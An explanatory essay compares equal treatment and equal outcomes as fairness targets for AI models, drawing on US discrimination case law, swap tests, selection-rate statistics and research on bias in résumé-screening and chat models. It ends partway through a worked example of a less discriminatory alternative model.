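# Equal treatment and equal outcomes as targets for fair AI behaviour

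## The two targets and the terms needed to compare them

An artificial intelligence (AI) model can be fair in at least two senses. Equal treatment means that it behaves the same way towards people whatever their race, sex, religion or similar trait. Equal outcomes means that its decisions favour different groups at similar rates. US courts have worked with a version of this distinction since 1971, when the Supreme Court decided *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a case about hiring and promotion. It now matters to companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These companies shape a model's behaviour with numerical rewards, and a reward for one kind of fairness can work against the other.

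### A running example

Suppose an employer uses a language model to screen 1,000 job applicants, 500 from group A and 500 from group B. The model scores each application and passes everyone above a single cut-off to a human recruiter. It passes 200 applicants from group A and 120 from group B. The selection rate, the share of a group's applicants who receive the favourable outcome, is therefore 40% for group A (200/500) and 24% for group B (120/500).

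Someone who cares about equal treatment may see nothing wrong here, because applicants from both groups needed the same score. If fewer members of group B passed, perhaps fewer of them had the experience the job requires, and the screening did not cause that. Someone who cares about equal outcomes sees that an applicant from group A had a far better chance of reaching the recruiter. The single cut-off does little to reassure this person, since the score may depend on things that are more common in group A and have little to do with the job, such as an unbroken work history.

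This disagreement is only partly factual, so evidence about what the score predicts would narrow it but not settle it. If the score predicts job performance very well, but group B has fewer high scorers because its members went to worse schools, the employer has treated everyone alike and also passed on an old disadvantage. A more accurate model would not necessarily help. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), a study of résumé screening, cites research on credit markets in which machine learning improved predictions but also widened the disparities between racial groups.

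Applying a single cut-off to everyone also doesn't prove that a model treats people equally. The model could still give two otherwise identical applications different scores because one carries a woman's name, so an auditor has to look at how it produced the scores.

### Terms from US law

A protected attribute is a trait, such as race, sex, age or religion, whose use in decisions the law restricts. The main US statute for employment is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 (codified in Title 42 of the U.S. Code), which covers race, color, religion, sex and national origin. Separate statutes cover age and disability.

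Disparate treatment is the legal claim that an employer, landlord or other decision-maker treated someone worse because of a protected attribute, such as age. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) lists 15 US enforcement actions, including one in which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for job discrimination, accused the company iTutor of using recruiting software that rejected women over 55 and men over 60. The case was settled. Disparate treatment claims usually depend on intent or motive, which is a difficulty when a model makes the decision.

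Disparate impact is the legal claim that a neutral practice disproportionately harms one group without adequate justification, and it requires no proof of intent. Chien and colleagues list another settled case, involving SafeRent, whose tenant-screening program allegedly had a disparate impact on low-income Black and Hispanic applicants with housing vouchers.

Disparate impact law does not require equal outcomes. Under Title VII, a person who challenges a hiring practice must first show that it causes a disparate impact. The employer can then defend the practice as related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If that defence succeeds, the challenger can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. The statute also states that it does not require employers to prefer members of any group because of a numerical imbalance. The U.S.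 Supreme Court set similar limits for housing in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015). It allowed disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act by five votes to four, but held that a statistical disparity alone cannot create liability and that the law targets only "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers".

The gap between 40% and 24% in the running example is wide enough to fail the four-fifths rule, a screening test that US agencies have used, but the employer could still win a legal case by showing that the score measures something the job needs. The disparate impact doctrine is also in dispute. In June 2026 the Justice Department advised the EEOC that its disparate impact guidelines violate the Constitution, although Zheliabovskii (2026) notes in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* that the opinion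 neither changes Title VII nor ends private lawsuits.

### Terms for measuring a model

Researchers who test models need properties they can compute, and two of these roughly match the two targets.

Counterfactual consistency is the property that a model's behaviour stays the same when only the protected attribute in the input changes. A swap test checks for it by comparing the model's answers to two inputs that differ only in that attribute, for example one résumé under a man's name and then under a woman's. When the answer is a score or a yes or no, the comparison is simple. Free text is harder, because a model rarely writes the same paragraph twice. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, therefore ignore exact wording and look at an answer's conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone. Their definition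 requires each such behaviour to be about equally probable under both versions of the prompt:

P(behaviour | version with attribute *a*) ≈ P(behaviour | version with attribute *a′*)

Outcome parity means that groups receive a favourable outcome at equal, or nearly equal, rates. The screening model in the example lacks it because the groups' rates differ by 16 percentage points.

A model can have either property without the other. If the screening model gives identical applications identical scores, it is counterfactually consistent, but the 16-point gap remains. If the employer adds points to every application from group B until both groups pass at the same rate, the model reaches outcome parity but fails any swap test, because moving an applicant from one group to the other now changes the score.

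Both properties differ from their legal counterparts. Chien and colleagues criticise the machine-learning literature for equating disparate treatment with any use of a protected variable, which leaves out intent, and disparate impact with any disproportionate outcome, which leaves out justification. A swap test or a table of selection rates can support a legal claim but is not enough to establish one.

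Proxies complicate both measurements. A proxy is a feature, such as a name or postcode, that carries information about a protected attribute. An employer who deletes race from every application but keeps the postcode may have removed very little of the information about race. A swap test that changes only the stated race would miss a model's reliance on postcodes, while a comparison of selection rates would detect the effect but not its source. Suppose 10 of the 16 points in the example come from differences in relevant experience and 6 from the model's use of postcodes. If the split were reversed, the selection rates would be the same, but the employer's defence would be much weaker. *PopResume* (2026), a study of résumé screeners, makes this point about US law generally: statistics establish a disparity, and liability then depends on whether it arises through permissible or impermissible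 routes.

### Judging people, answering users and depicting groups

In the running example, a model judges people. Language models also answer users and portray groups, and the two targets apply differently to each activity.

Lawyers and statisticians developed these ideas for hiring, lending and tenant screening, where there are applicants, a favourable outcome and rates to compare. One current dispute involves Workday, a maker of personnel systems. A job seeker alleges that its software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*). A hearing on whether the dispute can proceed as a class action is due in March 2027 (Columbus' BIN 1230, 2026, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*).

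A model's bias can run in an unexpected direction. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) tested 29 models on artificial candidate profiles for 177 US occupations, with qualifications and demographic traits stated explicitly. Among otherwise identical candidates, models trained to follow instructions selected women 13% more often than men and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, but disabled candidates 6% less often than those without a disability. In earlier experiments, human employers had given Black applicants 32% fewer positive responses than equally qualified white applicants. By the standard of equal treatment, all three model effects are faults. A supporter of equal outcomes might welcome two of them, but the study does not show that they would produce equal outcomes. It compared matched candidates, and in a real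 pool, where qualifications differ between groups, Black applicants could still pass at a lower rate. The pattern is also unstable over time, since *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* found that racial bias in résumé screening changes direction between model generations.

When a model answers a user, it might treat that user unfairly. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, an OpenAI study, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) call fairness to the user first-person fairness and point out that people more often use a chatbot to write their own résumé than to screen other people's. The model may have the user's name or be able to infer more about them. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) signalled race and gender to models through first names, earlier conversations and explicit statements, and also signalled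 race through dialect. They asked whether a symptom warranted a visit to the doctor, what starting salary to request, or whether an employer was breaking the law. They chose questions whose right answer does not depend on who is asking, so any systematic difference between groups counts as bias.

Equal treatment is fairly easy to apply to ordinary conversations with an AI, but outcome parity mostly isn't, because these conversations contain no favourable outcome to count. Eloundou and colleagues make this argument. They instead compared answers to the same request under different user names, looking for differences in quality and for harmful stereotypes. One request was for simple projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If a model tends to interpret it the first way for women and the second way for men, each user still gets a sensible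 answer, and the pattern is visible only across many conversations. The study found no significant difference in quality between genders. Harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1% of answer pairs on random English prompts, though the rate for one older model exceeded 2% when users asked it to write a story.

The swap test is hard to apply to depictions because a user who asks for a picture of a doctor has named no protected attribute to change. A tester can instead examine the mix of people across many pictures, but needs a target to compare it with. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, found that over two-thirds of the doctors and chief executives that image models drew had light skin. A developer could aim for equal shares of six skin types, about 16.7% each, or follow the composition of the profession, which in one illustration from the paper is 55.2% White,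 19.7% Asian and 5.8% Black. These targets would produce very different mixes, and both have a claim to be fair. Nizam and Davis do not choose between them, but ask whoever runs the system to declare a target so that others can object to it and check the images against it. For a prompt like "a smiling person", no population statistics exist to follow, so someone has to choose the mix.

An unsuitable target can produce absurd results. In February 2024, Google suspended image generation in its Gemini chatbot after the chatbot drew female popes and racially diverse soldiers of the Wehrmacht, Nazi Germany's army, as *Beyond Overcorrection* (2025) recounts. Similar diversity might suit a picture of a doctor, but in these images it was historically inaccurate.

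That episode illustrates a distinction that applies to all three activities. Some requests are invariant, meaning the right answer should not vary with the protected attribute, and others are dependent, meaning it must. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a clothing shop that forbids headwear. US law requires employers to reasonably accommodate religious practice, so a model that treats a hijab and a baseball cap alike gets the law wrong. Of the 37 fairness benchmarks the paper reviewed, 32 used identical treatment as the standard. The paper also separates questions of fact, such as whether the US military draft applies to women, from questions of value, such as whether employers should make extra efforts to recruit from a particular group. A developer can look up the answer to a question of fact, but somebody has to take a position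 on a question of value.

### How rewards shape a model

Much of a chatbot's behaviour comes from a training stage that uses rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic method in three steps. Developers begin with a language model that can follow a user's questions. Next, they collect human preferences between answers and use them to train a separate reward model to score answers. Finally, the language model produces sample answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the language model. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that this adjustment makes preferred answers more likely and others less likely. Lambert cautions that the score is at best a stand-in for what developers want.

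This procedure promotes fairness only if the scores reward it. Suppose a model drafts four answers to a salary question from a user named Emily, all recommending about $120,000, and four to the same question from a user named Lakisha, all recommending about $110,000. A widely used training algorithm, group relative policy optimization, rates each answer against the other answers to the same prompt. It reinforces the clearest answer to each user, and the $10,000 difference has no effect. According to Demir and colleagues, ordinary reward training cannot enforce counterfactual consistency because it never compares the two versions of the prompt. Outcome parity is even harder to enforce, because a selection rate is a property of a whole pool of applicants and the score for one answer contains no information about it.

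Training that isn't designed for either target can reduce or increase a model's bias. Eloundou and colleagues found that stereotyping in chat answers was roughly 3 to 12 times smaller after reinforcement learning than before it. Wang, Shen and Thaler compared ten pairs of models before and after post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, and found that it increased the advantage of female candidates by 396% and the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%. The two studies measured different behaviours, so they do not contradict each other, but together they give developers little reason to assume that general training for helpful answers will achieve either target.

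Somebody therefore has to write the target down before training begins. Demir and colleagues built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender. They needed a labelling policy to decide in which pairs the difference should matter, and developed it with domain experts. A similar policy for the screening model would have to state whether selection rates of 40% and 24% count as a failure, and what evidence about the job would justify the difference.

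## How US law tests for unequal treatment

Title VII forbids an employer to discriminate against "any individual" because of a protected attribute. To win a disparate treatment claim, a person therefore has to prove that the attribute caused the worse treatment and that the employer acted intentionally. Courts developed the ways of proving both points for cases about human decision-makers. When a model makes the decision, the cause is often easier to prove, and the intent much harder.

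### Rules that name the protected attribute

The simplest case is an employer whose rule openly mentions the attribute. The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power once required its 2,000 female employees to contribute 14.84% more to its pension fund each month than comparable men, because women live longer on average and the average woman's pension therefore cost more. As a result, a woman took home less than a man on the same salary.

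In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court held that requiring women to contribute more than men to a pension plan because women live longer on average violated Title VII. Neither side disputed the statistics, but many women die younger than the average man, and those women paid extra throughout their careers for years of pension they would never collect. The Court wrote that "even a true generalization about the class is an insufficient reason" for disqualifying someone it does not fit. The department argued that without the surcharge, men would subsidise women. The Court answered that all group insurance involves such subsidies (unmarried workers help to pay for the pensions of married ones) and that Title VII contains no defence based on cost. It also rejected the argument that the rule concerned longevity and not sex, because the department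 had used no predictor of longevity other than sex.

Chief Justice Burger, dissenting in part in *City of Los Angeles Department of Water v. Manhart*, thought it rational for employers to rely on separate actuarial tables for men and women. Actuaries had used such tables since at least 1843, and no employer can know in advance when a particular employee will die. The majority did not deny that employers must make predictions, but held that Congress had barred them from using certain traits to do so, however accurate the results.

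*Manhart* matters for machine learning because training rewards a model for finding true generalisations. Suppose the screening model learns from an employer's records that women leave the job sooner on average, and takes a few points off every woman's score. Its predictions might improve, but an employer who deliberately adopted that adjustment would break the law. Title VII lets an employer insist on a particular sex, religion or national origin where the job genuinely requires it, but the exception is narrow and never covers race.

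### When the employer gives another reason

Most employers who face a discrimination claim deny it and offer an innocent explanation. The usual method for testing the explanation comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973). Green, a Black mechanic and civil rights activist, lost his job in a round of layoffs at an aircraft manufacturer and joined a protest in which drivers stalled their cars on the roads to the plant. When the company later advertised for mechanics, it turned him down and cited the protest. The Court set out three steps:

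1. The applicant makes an initial ("prima facie") case. Green could do this by showing that he belonged to a racial minority, that he applied for an open job and was qualified, that the company rejected him, and that it went on looking for people with his qualifications.
2. The employer states a legitimate, nondiscriminatory reason.
3. The applicant gets a chance to show that this reason is a pretext. Green might show, for example, that the company had kept or hired white workers who took part in similar illegal acts.

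The first step is easy to pass, but many claims fail at the third. In *Holloway v. Procter & Gamble Manufacturing Company* (2026), a federal appeals case from the Fifth Circuit, an employee alleged that the company treated him worse than his non-white colleagues. The company had fired him for breaking its purchasing policy and for charging about $215 for personal gas and a dinner to a corporate card. He passed the first step but lost at the third, without a trial, because his only evidence of pretext was his own testimony, which he said rested on how he and other people felt.

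This procedure is poorly suited to screening models. A qualified applicant whom the model rejects can probably make the initial case. The employer then replies that the score fell below the cut-off, which is true and may be, as far as the employer knows, the whole explanation. The Court designed the third step to expose a concealed motive, but there may not be one here, and the applicant instead needs to know what produced the score.

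*McDonnell Douglas* described the applicant as a member of a racial minority, and some appeals courts added a requirement for plaintiffs from majority groups. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, said that an Ohio agency had passed her over in favor of a lesbian candidate, then demoted her and given her job to a gay man. The lower courts rejected her claim because she had not shown "background circumstances" suggesting that the agency was the unusual employer that discriminates against the majority. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously struck down this requirement in *Ames v. Ohio Dept. of Youth Services* (2025), because Title VII protects individuals and draws no distinction between majority and minority groups. The decision changed the rule in 20 states and the District of Columbia, according to CBS News.

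After *Ames*, an employer can't assume that a bias towards a disadvantaged group is legally safer than a bias against one. The models that Wang, Shen and Thaler tested favoured women and Black candidates over otherwise identical men and white candidates. A white man who lost a job because of that preference could sue under the same standard as anyone else, which includes proving intent. A comment in the Harvard Law Review, *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), interprets the decision as reaffirming an "anticlassification" view of equality, under which sorting people by race is objectionable whichever group gains. Chien and colleagues contrast this with anti-subordination, the view that law should dismantle hierarchies between groups even if that requires taking group membership into account.

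The three-step test may not last. In *Ames*, Justice Thomas wrote separately that it has no basis in the text of Title VII and can demand too much of employees before trial. Two of the three judges in *Holloway* agreed, though they still had to apply it. The Supreme Court declined to reconsider the test in January 2026 (Gurrieri, 2026, *High Court Turns Down Chance To Review McDonnell Douglas*). The Eleventh Circuit, another appeals court, lets employees who fail the first step proceed on the evidence as a whole, according to the National Law Review. *Stripping Title VII Down to Its Bare Essentials* (2025) predicts that judges would dismiss far fewer cases before trial if the test disappeared. That would help an applicant whose best evidence is an experiment on the model rather than a contradiction in the employer's explanation.

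### But-for causation and mixed motives

Underneath these procedures lies the question of what "because of" means. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020) concerned employers who had allegedly fired workers for being gay or transgender. The Court held that "because of" sex requires only that sex be a but-for cause, meaning that the outcome would have been different without it. To find out, a court should "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". If an employer fires a man for being attracted to men but would keep a woman who is attracted to men, his sex is a but-for cause. In symbols, discrimination appears when

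decision(attribute *a*, everything else) ≠ decision(attribute *a′*, everything else)

This is a counterfactual question. Nobody can rerun a real hiring decision with the same applicant as a member of the other sex, so a court has to infer the answer from comparable employees, remarks and records. But a tester can rerun a model's decision with the applicant's sex changed, as in a swap test.

It is hard to decide what "everything else" should include. The employers in *Bostock* objected that replacing a gay man with a woman attracted to men changes both sex and sexual orientation. They argued that the right comparison was a woman attracted to women, whom they would also have fired. The Court replied with the example of an employer who hires only men as mechanics and only women as secretaries. If conformity to gender roles had to stay fixed, a court would compare a woman who wanted to be a mechanic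 with a man who wanted to be a secretary. The employer would reject both, so the comparison would miss obvious discrimination.

That reply is convincing for the mechanic, but the method works less well in other cases. If an employer fires bisexual people, changing an employee's sex makes no difference, because the employee is still bisexual and would still be fired. The simple comparison therefore shows no sex discrimination. The result depends partly on which traits the tester holds fixed, which the but-for test does not specify.

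Under *Bostock*, an employer cannot defend disparate treatment by showing that outcomes were equal across groups. An employer who fires Hannah for being insufficiently feminine and Bob for being insufficiently masculine may treat men and women about equally overall, but has discriminated against both Hannah and Bob. By the same logic, a screening model that marked down women who applied for engineering jobs and men who applied for nursing jobs could select both sexes at the same overall rate and still treat individuals unlawfully.

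Nor must the attribute be the only cause. An employer who fires only those women who support the Yankees acts because of sex, even though the baseball team matters too. Congress went further in 1991 and allowed an employee to win by showing that a protected trait was a "motivating factor", even if other factors also motivated the decision. Suppose the cut-off is 70 and the screening model takes 5 points off women's scores:

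- A woman who scores 67 would have scored 72 as a man. Her sex is a but-for cause of her rejection.
- A woman who scores 60 would have scored 65 as a man and failed anyway. Her sex is not a but-for cause, but it counted against her and might qualify as a motivating factor.

If the employer proves it would have made the same decision anyway, the second woman cannot collect damages, though a court can still declare the practice unlawful and award legal fees. A tester would need to compare scores to find the penalty, because looking only at who passes would overlook her. It is less clear that a number inside a model can "motivate" anything, which brings back the problem of intent.

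### What the Constitution adds

Title VII covers private and public employers, but the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection binds only government bodies, such as a city that uses a model to hire police officers or an agency that uses one to award benefits. In equal protection cases, courts first ask whether the government has openly classified people by a protected trait.

If the government has classified people by race, a challenger does not need to prove a hostile purpose. The court applies strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the classification serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored, meaning that it relies on race no more than that interest requires. Few racial classifications pass this test, and the race-conscious admissions programmes in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) failed it. Courts apply a somewhat easier test to classifications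 by sex, requiring the government to show an important objective and a means substantially related to it.

If the rule is neutral on its face, the challenger must prove a discriminatory purpose. The Supreme Court established this in *Washington v. Davis* (1976). Black applicants had failed a written test for police recruits in Washington, D.C., far more often than white applicants, but the Court held that the unequal results alone did not violate the Constitution.

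*Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979) shows how hard it is to prove discriminatory purpose. Massachusetts considered every qualifying veteran for civil service jobs ahead of any non-veteran. Helen Feeney, a non-veteran, passed several examinations but repeatedly ranked below male veterans with lower scores. Fewer than 2% of the state's veterans were women (Karst, *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney*), so the legislature almost certainly foresaw that the law would mostly benefit men. The U.S. Supreme Court still upheld it. The Court held that discriminatory purpose means choosing a course at least partly "because of" its harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" that harm. Massachusetts had always treated women with military service as veterans, and the lower court had accepted that it did not pass the law to give men an advantage (Civil Rights Litigation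 Clearinghouse, *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney*).

*Feeney* left the intent standard "virtually useless" as a test of race and gender discrimination, according to *Intent & Equal Protection* (1983). That overstates the problem a little, since courts can infer a purpose from circumstances and officials sometimes leave a revealing record. But the critics have a point about indifference, because a law can pass the test even if the legislature cared nothing about women's careers, as long as it didn't set out to damage them.

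A city that feeds applicants' race into the screening model faces strict scrutiny, even if race moves each score by a single point. If the model never receives race but passes 40% of one group and 24% of the other, the city faces strict scrutiny only if someone proves that it wanted that result.

### Whether a model can act "because of" race

A model's scores can satisfy the causal element of a disparate treatment claim even if the model has no intentions. If the screening model gives an application 74 under a name common among white Americans and 68 under one common among Black Americans, with nothing else changed, the racial signal in the name caused the difference, in *Bostock*'s sense of "cause".

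Chien and colleagues' example of disparate treatment is an algorithm that explicitly uses protected attributes or their proxies to treat people differently. The decision to include the attribute can establish intent. Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, puts more weight on what developers overlook. They may miss bias in their data or make mistakes, and these innocent omissions can reproduce past prejudice. If most algorithmic bias arises this way, a law that requires proof of intent will miss most of it.

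The precedents support a middle position. Hostility is unnecessary, because the Los Angeles department had none, but it knowingly chose to apply a rule that depended on sex. *Bostock* likewise refers to an employer "intentionally setting out a rule that makes hiring turn on race or religion". A programmer who enters sex as a variable has set such a rule, and so has an employer who instructs a language model to prefer younger candidates. The age limits that iTutor's software allegedly applied would be another example.

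Disparate treatment is harder to apply when a language model has learned a preference for certain names from its training text, because nobody chose the preference and perhaps nobody knows about it. A court could hold the employer liable on causation alone. That would protect applicants better, but it would drop the word "intentionally" from the Supreme Court's definition. Under existing precedents, an employer who does not know about the preference is probably not liable for disparate treatment, so the applicant would have to rely on disparate impact.

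### Removing the attribute when proxies remain

Deleting race and sex from every application may not protect an employer, because *Bostock* shows that ignorance of an applicant's race is not always a defence. The U.S. Supreme Court imagined an application form with a single box for anyone who is "either black or Catholic". An employer who rejects everyone who ticks it never learns any individual's race or religion, but has still made hiring depend on them.

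Real proxies are rarely this obvious. Katyal describes how Facebook sorted users by "ethnic affinity", which she calls a euphemism for race, and let advertisers exclude some of those groups from their ads. Facebook at first defended the categories, then withdrew them for housing, credit and employment ads. An advertiser who used such a category to keep Black users from seeing a job ad would have a discriminatory purpose, even though the category wasn't labelled "race".

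Even a very strong correlation with a protected trait does not by itself make a rule unequal treatment. Veteran status in Massachusetts predicted sex far better than most postcodes predict race, but the Court treated the state's preference for veterans as neutral because it also disadvantaged many men and the state had a separate reason for it. The box in *Bostock* differs because race and religion are part of its definition. An employer who excludes a postcode commits disparate treatment if the aim is to exclude its Black residents, but not if the aim is to have staff living near the warehouse.

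With a trained model, there may be no such reason to examine. The model may give weight to postcodes because past managers favoured certain neighbourhoods, but the data doesn't include the managers' motives. The but-for comparison doesn't help much, because a model that never receives race will pass any test that changes only race. With a language model, removing race from the input may not be possible, since names, schools and clubs can reveal it in ordinary text.

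Finding a proxy's effect usually requires data on race, so strict blindness to race can also hinder a remedy. Chien and colleagues report that some scholars consider race-aware systems impermissible disparate treatment, while others accept them with proper safeguards. The disparate treatment objection is strongest when race changes an applicant's score, and weaker when a developer uses race only to discover that postcodes are distorting the scores and then removes postcodes for everyone.

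### Whose intent counts

Title VII mainly targets employers, so it makes sense to start with the deployer's intent. Suppose an employer learns from an audit that its model lowers scores for names common among Black applicants, but keeps the model because it is cheap. The employer could cite *Feeney* and argue that it acted in spite of this effect. *Manhart* seems the closer precedent, because the employer knows that a racial signal itself lowers individual scores and chose to keep using the rule to save money. *Feeney* would fit better if the audit had shown only that the model passed 40% of one group and 24% of the other.

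This distinction may protect an employer that never tests the model, because testing could give it the knowledge that makes it liable for disparate treatment. The employer with the tick-box could not protect himself by avoiding information, because he had written the rule himself.

The developer may know much more, because it chose the training data and saw the test results. But a company that only sells software may not count as an employer or employment agency under Title VII, and what it knows is not automatically attributed to the customer. Other statutes can reach developers more directly. In 2022 the Justice Department settled a Fair Housing Act case with Meta over its own system for delivering housing ads. According to Chien and colleagues, Meta had to stop using characteristics such as race and gender in its ad targeting and pay $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Act. Because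 the case settled, it did not decide what counts as intent.

Courts sometimes attribute a biased supervisor's motives to the company, and one could also treat a model this way. The analogy works for causation, since either can change an applicant's outcome because of race, but it assumes that the model has a motive. A court would want to see a model's remark that a candidate "may leave to have children", but such explanations are unreliable because a model's stated reasons may not match what determined its score. Repeated comparisons in which only the protected attribute changes are better evidence of cause. Evidence of intent has to come from the instructions people gave the model, the variables they chose, and what they did after reading an audit.

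## How US law tests for unequal outcomes

An applicant who cannot prove that an employer intended to discriminate has to rely on disparate impact. Such a claim starts with a gap in outcomes between two groups, but most of the law concerns what else the applicant and the employer have to prove.

### From *Griggs* to the Civil Rights Act of 1991

The doctrine began with a dispute at a power station in North Carolina where 14 of the 95 employees were Black. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's ruling in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971), the company had employed Black workers only in its Labor Department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the other departments. It dropped this policy in 1965, the year Title VII took effect, but then required a high school diploma to transfer out of Labor. It also introduced aptitude tests and set the pass mark near the national median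 for high school graduates, so about half of all graduates would have failed.

These requirements applied to everyone, and the lower courts found no intent to discriminate, but the effects were very unequal. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In a separate case, the EEOC had found that 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates passed a set of tests that included the two Duke Power used.

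The U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously against the company. Black employees had attended inferior segregated schools, so the new requirements kept them out of better jobs. Duke Power paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who went back to finish high school, but the Court held that good intent does not excuse "built-in headwinds" unrelated to the job. The Court wrote that a test must measure "the person for the job, and not the person in the abstract". Duke Power had not studied whether diplomas or test scores predicted performance, and white employees who had joined before the diploma rule were doing well without diplomas.

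If Duke Power had shown that the tests predicted good work, it could have kept them with the same pass rates.

Eighteen years later, a more sceptical majority of the U.S. Supreme Court made these claims harder to win in *Wards Cove Packing Company, Inc v. Atonio* (1989). The case concerned Alaskan salmon canneries where non-white workers held most of the unskilled jobs and white workers held most of the better-paid ones. The workers who sued compared the racial makeup of these two groups of jobs. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the Court feared that liability based on such statistics would lead to racial quotas. The Court wanted to compare the people in the better-paid jobs with the people in the labour market who were qualified to do them. The workers also had to show which specific practice caused the disparity. Employers no longer had to prove business necessity.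 They only had to produce some evidence of a legitimate reason, which the workers then had to disprove.

Congress reversed much of this in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which wrote disparate impact into Title VII and put the burden of proving business necessity back on employers. Plaintiffs must still identify a specific practice, but if the elements of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis, they may challenge the process as a whole. That exception could help applicants whose résumés are scored by a language model, because it may be impossible to say which part of a résumé produced the score.

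### Proving a disparity

The four-fifths rule compares selection rates by division. For the employer with 500 applicants from each group:

24% ÷ 40% = 0.60

This is below 0.80, so the screening model fails. Group B would have needed a rate of 32%, or 40 more successful applicants, to reach the threshold.

The ratio takes no account of chance. A two-proportion test does, by dividing the gap by the amount of random variation to expect if both groups shared the overall selection rate of 32%:

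z = (0.40 − 0.24) ÷ √(0.32 × 0.68 × (1/500 + 1/500)) ≈ 5.4

Courts often treat a z of about 2 or more as evidence that chance is an unlikely explanation. At 5.4, luck would produce so large a gap less than once in ten million tries. The two calculations can disagree, as the invented pools in the lower rows show:

| Applicants in each group | Selection rates | Ratio | Four-fifths rule | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
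| 500 | 40% and 24% | 0.60 | Fails | 5.4 |
| 10 | 40% and 20% | 0.50 | Fails | 1.0 |
| 50,000 | 40% and 36% | 0.90 | Passes | 13.0 |

Two more successful applicants would erase the gap in the pool of 10. In the pool of 50,000, the gap is almost certainly real and affects about 2,000 people, but it is not flagged under the ratio test.

Federal agencies use the four-fifths rule to screen employers for investigation. It is not the legal standard under Title VII, which contains no numerical threshold. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other federal agencies issued in 1978. Under the Guidelines, a smaller difference can matter, and a larger one may mean little when the numbers are small.

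An employer also can't defend a screening test by balancing the results later. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a written test for promotion. The state then promoted about 23% of all the Black candidates and 14% of all the white ones. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that this final result did not excuse the test, because Title VII protects the individuals who failed it. The employer in the running example therefore couldn't defend against a claim by hiring equal numbers from both groups after the model had made its selection, because that would not help a qualified member of group B whose application no recruiter saw.

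### Proving what caused it

*Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015) shows that a claim can fail despite clear statistics. The department awarded federal tax credits to developers of low-income housing. From 1999 to 2008, it approved credits for 49.7% of the proposed units for non-elderly tenants in areas where less than 10% of residents were white, but only 37.4% in areas where at least 90% were. A Dallas non-profit argued that this kept Black tenants out of white suburbs. The Supreme Court allowed such claims but told lower courts to apply a "robust causality requirement", so that defendants would not be liable for disparities they did not create. When the case returned to the trial court, the non-profit lost because it had not identified a specific policy that caused the pattern.

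Lower courts have disagreed about how demanding this requirement is. It is better read to mean that the practice must cause the unequal exclusion, whoever caused the underlying inequality. The diploma rule in *Griggs* did that, because the employees it excluded could otherwise have transferred. A reading that held defendants responsible only for differences they created would make *Griggs* look wrongly decided, since Duke Power did not run the segregated schools.

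A screening model with a fixed cut-off is easy to identify as a practice, but its effect is harder to isolate. Suppose again that experience accounts for 10 of the 16 points and postcodes for 6. The employer will say that it did not create the difference in experience and that the comparison should include only qualified applicants. Even if a court agrees, the 6 points remain, and they result from the model's use of postcodes in rejecting applicants.

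### Proving that the practice is necessary

Once the applicant has proved that a practice caused a disparity, the employer usually defends it with a validation study, which checks whether people with higher scores do the job better.

High accuracy is not enough if the model predicts the wrong thing. A model trained on past hiring decisions may reproduce recruiters' choices almost perfectly, but that doesn't show the choices were good. Performance ratings are a better target, but they have problems too. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court rejected a validation study partly because it relied on supervisors' rankings of employees, and nobody could tell what criteria the supervisors had applied. A model trained on such rankings would have the same weakness.

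### Searching for a less discriminatory algorithm

The applicant's last way to win is to show that the employer could have used a less discriminatory alternative. Finding one for an interview or a written test might mean designing and trying out a new procedure. An employer that uses a model can train another one, and for most prediction problems many models are about equally accurate.

This is possible because an imperfect model's mistakes can fall on different people. Suppose that 180 applicants in group A and 160 in group B could do the job well, and that the employer compares its current model with an alternative:

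| | Current model | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Group A applicants passed | 200, of whom 140 are qualified | 176, of whom 128 are qualified |
| Group B applicants passed | 120, of whom 90 are qualified | 144, of whom 102 are qualified |
| Total passed | 320, of whom 230 are qualified | 320, of whom 230 are qualified |
| Total mistakes | 200 | 200 |
| Ratio of selection rates | 0.60 | 0.82 |

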